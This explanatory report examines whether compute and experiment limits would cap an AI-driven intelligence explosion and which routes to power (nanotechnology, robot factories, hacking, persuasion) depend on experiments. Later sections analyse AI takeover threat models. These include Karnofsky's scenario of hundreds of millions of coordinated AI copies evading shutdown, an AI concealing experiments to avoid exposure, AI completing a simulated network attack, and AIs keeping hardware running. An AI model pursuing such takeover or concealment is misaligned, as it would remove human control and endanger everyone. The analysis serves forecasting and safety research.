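Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, or 27 company-years in all. Computing became much cheaper relative to pay over that period, and their method looks at how the companies responded:

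ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/c) + a constant,

where w is the average wage and c is the price of a unit of computing. If pay doubles relative to the price of computing, a company with a σ of 2.58 will use six times as much computing per employee. A company with a σ of zero won't change the mix at all.

The estimate of σ was 2.58, which would mean no ceiling. But useful experiments may have to grow as models do, so Whitfill and Wu also tried a version that counts experiments near the size of the largest models, and it gave a σ of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

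The results conflict because companies' growing share of spending on computing can be explained in two ways. Computing was getting cheaper, so companies may have been using it to replace a more expensive input. But the largest models were growing so fast that each experiment at the frontier was getting more expensive. Companies may therefore have paid more because they had no substitute.

The data can't show which explanation is right. The researchers had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure of 90 per cent for the same company and year, although the two sources may define experiments differently. A constant error would barely affect the two estimates, but both could be wrong if the true proportion changed over the decade.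 Calculating computing prices differently also lowers the first estimate to 0.89, which implies a ceiling of around 300 when α is 0.5.

More recent work hasn't settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, or at least ask managers what they would do with twice as much of each. In his October 2026 paper, Tadepalli took a σ of 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of the economy rather than estimating it himself.

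### Why the ceiling may be high

If σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu's model allows an explosion only if ideas become easier to find as software improves, and so much easier that human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. They think this is fairly implausible. But their model assumes a fixed supply of experiments. Tom Davidson challenges this assumption, among others, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

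Davidson argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Better software would therefore increase both inputs, labour and experiments. A sceptic could reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that better software doesn't allow more of those, because companies use the savings to train better models. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, since the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. If these experiments were a strict bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

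He also objects to the use of economic statistics. Epoch AI had illustrated the bottleneck with a σ of 0.7 from American factories, which gives a ceiling of about 6. Estimates like this come from situations where the ratio of labour to equipment varied by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would go six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

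Davidson also thinks firms get around shortages when they have time to reorganise, and that AIs could reorganise research in days or weeks. They might rely on small experiments or improve the software that lets a model use tools, and only one such approach would have to work.

He considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, based on what he and the AI researchers he consulted think abundant labour could do. This is informed guesswork, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe in a lower ceiling. His best guess is that σ is between about 0.83 and 1, which would let an explosion begin but might stop it later. He defines an explosion as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year without more hardware, and puts the chance of one at 10 to 40 per cent.

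### When bigger models make the algorithms better

Davidson's argument about the past ten years has a weakness, because training runs were growing throughout. Some improvements to algorithms help large models much more than small ones, so the growth in computing may itself have produced part of the progress that researchers credit to software. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which a model's capability, C, depends on the quality of its algorithms, A, and its training compute, T:

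C = min(A, T) × T.

If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles the model's capability, but raising it further to 1,000 adds no capability until the company has more chips.

Forethought acknowledges that this could "very plausibly" block a software intelligence explosion. If algorithms would have improved only half as fast with training compute held constant, estimates of r should be halved, which lowers even the 1.89 for language models to about 0.95. Another possible explanation is that companies looked for algorithms that suit large models because they were building larger models, and they might find different ones if they stopped getting more chips.

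Chips also have to run the AI researchers. Tadepalli says this requires progress in both capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much research each unit of computing produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, while if only capability improves, the company spreads the same AI labour over more tasks.

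His model needs a rate of return above 1 for both. He estimates the return for capability at 3.45, partly from the growing length of software tasks that AI models can complete. For efficiency he divides its growth rate by the growth rate of research staff:

0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07.

When he varied the inputs within their plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulated cases. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Nearly half the uncertainty comes from the growth rate of efficiency, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten.

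Even if 1.07 is right, the acceleration could be slow. By the formula for r, efficiency would have to double about 15 times, a 30,000-fold gain, before doublings came twice as fast.

Tadepalli's model allows an explosion with a σ of 0.61 because the scarce input is human work on tasks that AI can't do, and AI keeps taking over more of those tasks. A shortage of experimental compute would not shrink in this way. He leaves this shortage out of the model, so his figure of 49 per cent applies only if no AI researcher has to wait for an experiment.

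### Techniques that no human has written about

AIs could also run short of data for learning to do AI research. Forethought starts its analysis at the point where a company would make as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. It expects AIs to reach this point while still needing far more data than a person to learn something new. They would make up for this with their speed, their numbers and the huge amount of human writing about current methods.

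Much of that writing would become less useful once the AIs changed the methods. A language model understands the transformer so well because its training data include millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that use it. If an AI invented a replacement, its own description would at first be the only text about the new design. Adding that description to the next model's training data wouldn't be enough, because a model that learns slowly needs examples of an idea in many settings. Improving the field's methods could therefore make the AIs worse at research. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax", and thinks the AIs could overcome it by writing millions of examples themselves or by finding training methods that need fewer.

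The other problem is the quality of training data. AI companies have improved it by filtering out bad text, hiring experts and turning real software into practice tasks, all of which draw on skills that people already have. To train a model well beyond human level, an AI would have to create examples better than any person's. It could think for longer than usual about each one, or set problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Forethought expects both methods to work, but more slowly than copying from experts.

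Forethought argues that neither problem would prevent acceleration, because each would slow every step by about the same proportion. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If every step takes 50 per cent longer, the times become six months and six weeks, so the second step is still four times as fast as the first. Forethought would be surprised if the two problems together more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion.

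This conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. Suppose three steps would otherwise take four months, two months and one month. If the data problems made them 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long, each would take six months and progress would not accelerate. The handicap might grow like that if each new method were further from anything people had written about. Forethought expects it to shrink, because AIs that had learned to master one unfamiliar method would find the next one easier. One reader of its essay doubted that an explosion could begin before AI learns about as efficiently as people do, because good judgement about research has to keep up with a changing field.

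Both remedies also use chips. Writing millions of examples, or thinking longer about each one, would leave the AIs less computing power for experiments. AI companies already use around 20 per cent of their computing power to generate data, according to guesses reported by Transformer.

The sources agree more about the period before an explosion. Forethought thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there are plenty of examples of code but few of good research judgement. Reed makes a similar point in Transformer about designing experiments, coordinating many projects and running enormous computing clusters. McIntyre gives the example of his own company, which builds tasks that train models to resist hidden malicious instructions. The work requires people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and he says the number available to hire is limited.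 But AI companies have an advantage over a firm trying to automate banking, because the work they want to record is their own.

### What the laboratories reported in 2026

AI companies have begun to publish measures of how much their models contribute to research. The first four rows below concern Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Cunningham and colleagues collect all these figures except the 26 per cent, which Anthropic published in September 2026.

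| Company | Measure | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Code added per engineer per day | About 8 times as many lines in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Research decisions on which Claude did better than people | 64% in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February |
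| Anthropic | Staff's estimate of how much more productive AI makes them | About 4 times |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing that runs its internal coding assistants | Grew 100-fold in six months, as reported in July 2026 |

All five are self-reported, and none directly measures how fast research is progressing. An eightfold increase in lines of code could come with a much smaller increase in useful ideas. OpenAI's 100-fold growth must have started from 1 per cent or less, since a share can't exceed 100 per cent. The growth is still good evidence that OpenAI considers the assistants a good use of chips that could have run experiments instead.

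The 26 per cent figure comes from a more systematic exercise. Anthropic divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, and the company hasn't published the list of tasks or the individual scores, so outsiders can't check the result.

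The companies' safety reports also describe uneven abilities. Recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on problems such as making a program run faster, but they mostly fail at complicated debugging problems. One would expect this pattern if AI does best where a computer can score each attempt quickly.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues use these figures to test whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines the results of many standard tests. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

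return to research × extra research effort per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1.

They set the first at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The second must therefore be above 1/6.5, or 0.15, which means each extra point has to make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

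Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. If Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive since then, their productivity would have risen by about 9 per cent per point, because 1.09¹⁶ is roughly 4. A rise of 15 per cent per point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times.

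They conclude that the loop is probably too weak at present but getting stronger. However, the threshold is very uncertain. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times, which would lower the threshold from 15 to about 7 per cent, below the staff's 9 per cent. If research inputs have recently grown much faster than threefold, as OpenAI's heavy use of coding assistants suggests, the threshold is instead higher than 15 per cent. Only the companies have the data to estimate it more precisely.

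A loop that passed the threshold could also weaken again because of Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from improving only one part of a process. If training a model has two parts that cost the same and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues call a period of growth that fades in this way a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most with improvements that take little compute to test, such as making a model run faster, and least with new designs, which researchers have to test by training models.

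The world's supply of AI computing has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and a company whose models earn more money can buy more of it. More computing would raise any limit on research, but adding it requires building data centres as well as improving software. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects.

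## Nanotechnology, factories and cyber attacks: which routes to power wait on experiments

AIs that could do research far faster than people would still have to turn that ability into power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder overcome all opposition. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence would gain such an advantage. According to Lawfare's review, the book leaves three questions open, including whether such an AI would succeed. How long an AI would take to gain power depends heavily on the route. New kinds of molecular machine would need new science, while robot factories could start from existing methods and hacking needs only computers.

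### Machines the size of molecules

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the most dramatic route in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the book. They point out that living cells already contain tiny machines. A ribosome joins amino acids in the order a genetic message specifies, so it can build almost any protein. Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and they can double their numbers in less than a day.

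Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers could do much better than biology. Evolution mostly keeps changes that help immediately, so it rarely finds a design that works only when complete. It also builds with proteins, which hold their shape through weak forces. A designer could use something closer to diamond and put each atom where it should go, a technique called mechanosynthesis. Eric Drexler analysed such machines in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Yudkowsky and Soares report that, by his calculations, tiny factories could copy themselves every hour.

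They argue that an AI could destroy all its rivals if it built such machines even a few months before anyone else. They write that the engineering "seems mostly like a cognitive challenge" and that testing shouldn't take very long. They call this their best guess, and the book's argument doesn't rely on it.

Another page of the supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, lists ways to shorten the testing. An AI could look for a faster test that is just as reliable, or combine several tests and work out the separate results by reasoning. It could also run many quick, unreliable tests at once. If each test is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority answer from 21 tests is right about 97 per cent of the time. Running more tests doesn't correct a flaw they all share.

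### The price of an accurate simulation

titotal, the computational physicist who examined the video of the falling apple, accepts that an AI with internet access could simply look up the laws of physics. The objection is that using them takes too much computing. Exact solutions are as far out of reach for materials as they are for proteins, and the more accurate approximations become expensive very quickly as the system grows.

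If a method's computing time rises as the power p of the number of atoms, doubling the atoms multiplies the time by 2ᵖ. Someone who runs a molecular-nanotechnology company said in reply to titotal that simulating the reactions of diamond mechanosynthesis well enough would take methods that scale as the seventh power, so twice as many atoms would take 128 times as long. The table compares this with two kinds of method whose computing time grows more slowly, assuming that each takes one minute on a small system.

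| Cost rises as | Twice the atoms | Ten times the atoms | Increase in size that a computer 1,000 times as fast allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third power | 8 minutes | 17 hours | 10 times |
| Fourth power | 16 minutes | 7 days | 5.6 times |
| Seventh power | 2 hours 8 minutes | 19 years | 2.7 times |

The last column shows why buying more chips would help little. Methods that need less computation scale better but are less accurate. titotal gives the example of the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material can't have. The band gap determines things like the colour of an LED. A popular third-power method often gets it wrong by a factor of two or more. A much more accurate fourth-power method was still off by 8 per cent for diamond, which has one of the simplest structures.

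These figures are for the methods people have found so far. Nobody has shown that every useful method must take as much computation, and a superintelligence might find one that takes less. titotal thinks nobody can be confident that it would, because there are mathematical limits to how accurate a quick calculation can be, and nobody knows where they are.

### Ten months with diamond

*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, by titotal, describes the Nanofactory Collaboration, a project to build with diamond that began in the early 2000s. Its scientists hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Their first goal was to pick up two carbon atoms with a fine tip, put them on a diamond surface and take the tip away.

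The hard part is getting the tip to release the atoms. At this scale it holds them with a chemical bond, so pulling it back can pull them off the surface again. titotal compares this to laying a brick with your hand glued to it. In an early simulation, the best tip failed four times out of five. In a later, more advanced simulation, it succeeded every time, which titotal finds hard to believe.

An experiment could have settled the matter, but the project's only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. The diamond surface is extremely difficult to image, and apparently only one group has ever managed it. Without an image, nobody could tell whether the two atoms had stayed in place. The team moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch.

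In this case the researchers couldn't complete even one round, because they had no instrument that could show them the result. Faster thinking wouldn't have changed that directly, though a better mind might have designed a better microscope or chosen silicon from the start.

titotal guesses that nanofactories are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all. Suppose half of that time would go on thinking and half on laboratory work. Infinitely fast thinking would still leave 30 years, and finishing in one year would require a 30-fold cut in the laboratory time. But the current rate is very low, since hardly anyone works on the problem. Readers of titotal's post knew of only two or three companies in the field. Some of the 60 years therefore comes from lack of money and interest, which a well-funded AI could make up for.

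Experiments can also expose an AI, as titotal points out, because the AI would need premises, equipment and people to run them. If each round of experiments had a 2 per cent chance of exposing a secret project, five rounds would expose it about 10 per cent of the time and 50 rounds about 64 per cent. An AI that needed fewer rounds would therefore be faster and harder to catch.

### Rougher models and biological parts

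A designer may not need accurate simulations for most of the work. The head of the nanotechnology company agrees that parts can be large and stiff enough, and move slowly enough, for methods that use much less computation to predict their behavior. Only the reactions that make the parts would then need computationally demanding chemistry simulations. Rough models might work there too, but researchers have to fit them to measurements, which the company head expects to take years of laboratory work. Simulations of diamond reactions that used little computation have already given very precise predictions that laboratory tests contradicted.

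Yudkowsky replies that the same kind of argument would once have ruled out predicting how proteins fold. People told him in 2008 that even a superintelligence couldn't do it, although he was claiming only that it could do so for proteins chosen because their folding was easy to predict. This is a good point about design in general, because an engineer can avoid the difficult proteins, while a biologist has to explain whichever ones an organism contains.

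AlphaFold learned from a large archive of measured protein structures, though, and nobody has such an archive for diamond machines. AlphaFold is much better evidence for building machines out of protein. Drexler argues in his newsletter post *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that deep learning has opened a path to molecular machinery through protein engineering. Yudkowsky and Soares would also start with proteins, made by ribosomes, which could then build tools from stronger materials.

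That plan only postpones some of the chemistry. titotal asks how a protein machine would stop two diamond-building tips from sticking together, and doubts that a wobbly protein would hold a tip better than a computer-controlled instrument. The prediction programs in the 2024 protein contest were also poor at estimating how strongly molecules bind, which matters a great deal for a machine that has to grip and release things.

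*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* argues that any designer, however clever, would need experiments to learn some facts about how a new kind of machinery interacts with itself and its surroundings. The essay limits this claim to machines that aren't based on living things. That limit is important because evolution has already tested proteins in water for billions of years.

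The disagreement was clearest over a thought experiment in which 10,000 of the best engineers have perfect memories and a billion years to think, but limited computing power and no useful experiments. One commenter gave them perhaps a 40 per cent chance of designing working nanotechnology. The company head gave them none, and compared the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back. That comparison is unfair, because the guesser has no information about the number of fingers, whereas the known laws of physics determine how carbon atoms react. But with limited computing power, the engineers may never be able to finish the calculation.

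Other readers thought the dispute mattered little, because a superintelligence could find some other weapon. Someone replied by comparing this to a ship's passenger who repeatedly warns that the boilers will explode and sink the ship. When an expert shows that the boilers are sound, the passenger says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. She may still be right, but the others should be slightly less worried than before. That seems fair, provided the other routes to power get the same scrutiny.

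### Starting from a named technology

Epoch AI would like researchers to examine more technologies this closely. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Epoch AI, 2026) responds to forecasts like that of the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects AIs to invent things such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two of taking over research. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AIs will improve that fast. But it says almost nobody has worked out how hard the technologies themselves are, and proposes a procedure with three steps:

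1. Choose one technology and define it concretely, such as a probe that can land near another star, copy itself from local materials and launch the copies onward.
2. State the assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long those AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Researchers would then vary the assumptions and see how the answer changed. For nanotechnology, they could compare AIs that work at human speed with AIs that work a hundred times faster.

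Predictions of this kind have sometimes come true. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets burning liquid fuel could go fast enough for space travel and that gunpowder rockets couldn't. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. The writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed communication satellites that hang over fixed points on the equator about 19 years before there were any. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples. The examples also show the difference between proving that something can work and making it work. Tsiolkovsky's calculation was right, but he couldn't have used it to predict how long engineers would spend on pumps and engines that blew up. The third step is about that kind of engineering work, and it's the hardest one to do on paper.

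Epoch AI argues that modeling weaker AIs can be informative even if, as others object, nobody can model a superintelligence. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. If the human-level AIs would fail, smarter ones might still succeed, but researchers would at least know which extra ability made the difference.

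### Solar panels that build more solar panels

Epoch AI could think of only one public study of the kind it wants, Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* (2026). Binder, a physicist at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, asks how fast an energy system could reproduce itself if robots did all the work.

He starts from energy payback time, which is how long a system takes to produce the energy that went into building it. A panel that costs 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day pays for itself in ten days. If all its output goes into making more panels, and those start producing at once, then

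shortest doubling time = 0.69 × payback time,

or about seven days. (The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.) Today's large solar installations take about a year to pay back their energy, mainly because their makers build them to last for decades. Binder designs everything to last one year. His panel is a plastic film, like the sheeting that farmers lay over soil, which robots would unroll and staple to the ground.

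The times below are for a system that stores power overnight and sends it 1,000 kilometres.

| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| The energy to make panels, cables and batteries | 7 days |
| The energy to build the factories as well | 13 days |
| The time that processing and construction take as well | 16 days |

Other versions of the system, with longer transport delays, take about ten days to a month to double. Epoch AI describes the result as doubling "on the scale of weeks".

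This is a limit for the energy system and not a forecast for the economy. An economy can't keep growing faster than its energy supply, but it can easily grow more slowly. Binder thinks robots and computer chips might be the tighter constraint, because they need long supply chains and advanced manufacturing. He also takes several inventions as given:

- AI that can do the work people do, and enough robots to mine, smelt, assemble and install everything.
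- Solar film with two thin layers of perovskite, a type of crystal, that survives a year outdoors at about 25 per cent efficiency. The laboratory record for such cells is 28 per cent, but nobody makes them at scale.
- Iron-air batteries with a cheap catalyst that lasts a year. Researchers have shown that it lasts for hundreds of hours.
- Very light factories for 36 different processes, which he designed on paper with help from Anthropic's Claude.

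He allows for "decades of engineering advances" to reach this point. The doubling in weeks therefore begins after most of the experiments are finished, so it isn't evidence that an AI would get through them quickly.

Some of those experiments may be less of an obstacle than they look. Testing whether a film lasts a year outdoors takes a year, unless someone has a reliable way to speed up its ageing. But in a system that doubled every 16 days, only about 2 per cent of the panels would be more than 90 days old. Film that failed after three months would hardly slow the growth, so builders could begin after a three-month test and improve the film as they went. The catalyst has already been shown to last hundreds of hours, which is roughly one doubling time.

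### Factories that use known methods

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also considers an economy without new inventions. He takes US government data on what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, then models replacing all workers with robots and chips and reinvesting all output in growth. In this model, physical production doubles in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Today's economy grows far more slowly, largely because extra factories are useless without extra workers to run them.

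The start would be slower, because the robots don't exist yet. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time and two more to double again. Robot production would go from almost nothing to roughly tens of millions a year within a few years. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* likewise predicts that industry would take off later and more slowly than AI research. Growth would begin with AIs directing human workers, which the essay estimates could raise output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories would come next and double about every year, and nanotechnology might eventually cut the doubling time to days or weeks.

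Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* objects that robot hardware isn't good enough. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while two recent robot hands have 17 and 94 sensors. Better hands need new materials, and simulation is a poor substitute for testing whether a material survives a month of hard use. On this view, AI would reduce the number of prototypes but couldn't remove the need for them.

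Binder thinks existing robot hardware is good enough for industry. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with simple metal hooks. A factory designed for robots wouldn't need human hands. A reader of Inference Magazine added that people learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, so a superintelligence should manage at least as well. These replies are persuasive for factory floors, where engineers can rearrange the work to suit the machine, but weaker for repairs in cramped or damaged places.

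Supply chains could also cause delays. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* points out that making more of one advanced product means making more of every component, getting plans approved and finding people to do the work. CERN, the European physics laboratory, spent $20 million and several years just planning its next collider. Binder's tables include the components but not permits or local opposition. He accepts that regulation would slow things down, though he expects some country to allow the robots for the profits.

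According to a forum post sharing Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That's a reasonable summary of what such tables can show.

The speed of growth affects whether a lead would give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. At one doubling a year, a two-year head start would mean four times the production. That would be a large military advantage, but rivals could see the factories going up and would have time to copy or attack them. At one doubling every 16 days, a two-month lead would mean about 13 times the energy supply. So the inventions on Binder's list, which still need testing, make a big difference to whether a lead would be decisive.

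### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AIs could defeat humanity without superintelligence or any new invention. He sets aside why they would want to, and assumes only that many AIs about as capable as people work together towards that goal.

His starting point is that training an AI takes vastly more computing than running it. The number of copies that could run for a year on the computing used in training is

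copies = computing used in training / computing that one copy uses in a year.

If training an AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and running a copy takes 10¹⁴ per second, each copy uses about 3 × 10²¹ in a year, so the computation used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimates several hundred million for an AI trained around 2036. That's more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money and rent more computers.

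He compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. They could do research, trade, recruit human allies and eventually find somewhere to run where nobody would switch them off. He thinks this would most likely begin with people building the AIs because they are profitable, and gradually putting them in charge of companies, robots and weapons.

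This argument doesn't depend on experiments, because the copies would use skills that people already have and technology that already works. One commenter on an Understanding AI article made a similar case, imagining millions of copies that pay or persuade people to do physical work for them. Another comment was about the need for physical experiments, for example to design a new rocket. But an AI wouldn't have to design a rocket if it gained control of a company that already makes them.

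The weak point is the assumption that the copies would act together. Copies that belong to different companies might have different goals, and people could use some copies to watch others. The owners of the computers can also turn them off. Karnofsky agrees this would make things harder for the AIs, but he doesn't think it should comfort anyone much.

### Hacking and persuasion

AI systems already have some of the skills that Karnofsky had in mind. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulation of a 32-step attack on a company's network, and AI models have completed all the steps in some runs. This shows that models can carry out a long attack, but not how often they would succeed against a real company with alert defenders. According to Binder, the US government put temporary export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its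 release because of such abilities.

A June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Someone who gives to charity after talking to a chatbot might still refuse to help it break the law, but an AI that could talk to millions of people would need only a few to agree.

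An AI gets quick feedback on both skills. A program works or fails within seconds, and the AI can practise on a copy of the software. A person answers within minutes, and a company that runs a popular chatbot sees a vast number of answers every day. In the time formula, the latency is short and many trials can run at once. Winning lasting loyalty or an election takes much longer, because people have to live through the events that change their minds.

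However, quick feedback can't supply missing facts. titotal imagines an AI that has chatted with an employee for a week and must guess the employee's password on the first try. If the password is the name of the employee's first cat, and the employee never mentioned the cat, the AI can't deduce it. The AI could try to find out, but each question might make someone suspicious. An attacker who must succeed before anyone notices can't use trial and error as freely as one in a simulation.

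### Keeping the machines running

Breaking into computers or winning people over doesn't give an AI lasting control. AIs run on chips, which need electricity, cooling and spare parts. As titotal points out, people have lived without electricity for most of their history, but an AI can't run without it. In an open conflict, people could cut the power or destroy data centres, though they would suffer terribly too.

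This is a strong objection to any plan that ends with a successful cyber attack. It is weaker against the slower scenario that Karnofsky expects, in which people keep the power stations running because they depend on the AIs, work for them or don't realise that anything is wrong. Governments and companies also hold power while relying on other people for repairs. An AI in that position would need human cooperation until it had built robots that could replace the workers, and until then people could withdraw their help.

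Binder estimates that, with known methods, that period would last several years even with plenty of investment. Most of that time would go into building factories and machines, since he assumes no new science. Chips would be especially hard to replace because their supply chains are long. If a tenth of an AI's chips failed each year and nobody made new ones, half would be gone in under seven years. That might be long enough to build a robot workforce, but the power stations would need people to run them from the first day.
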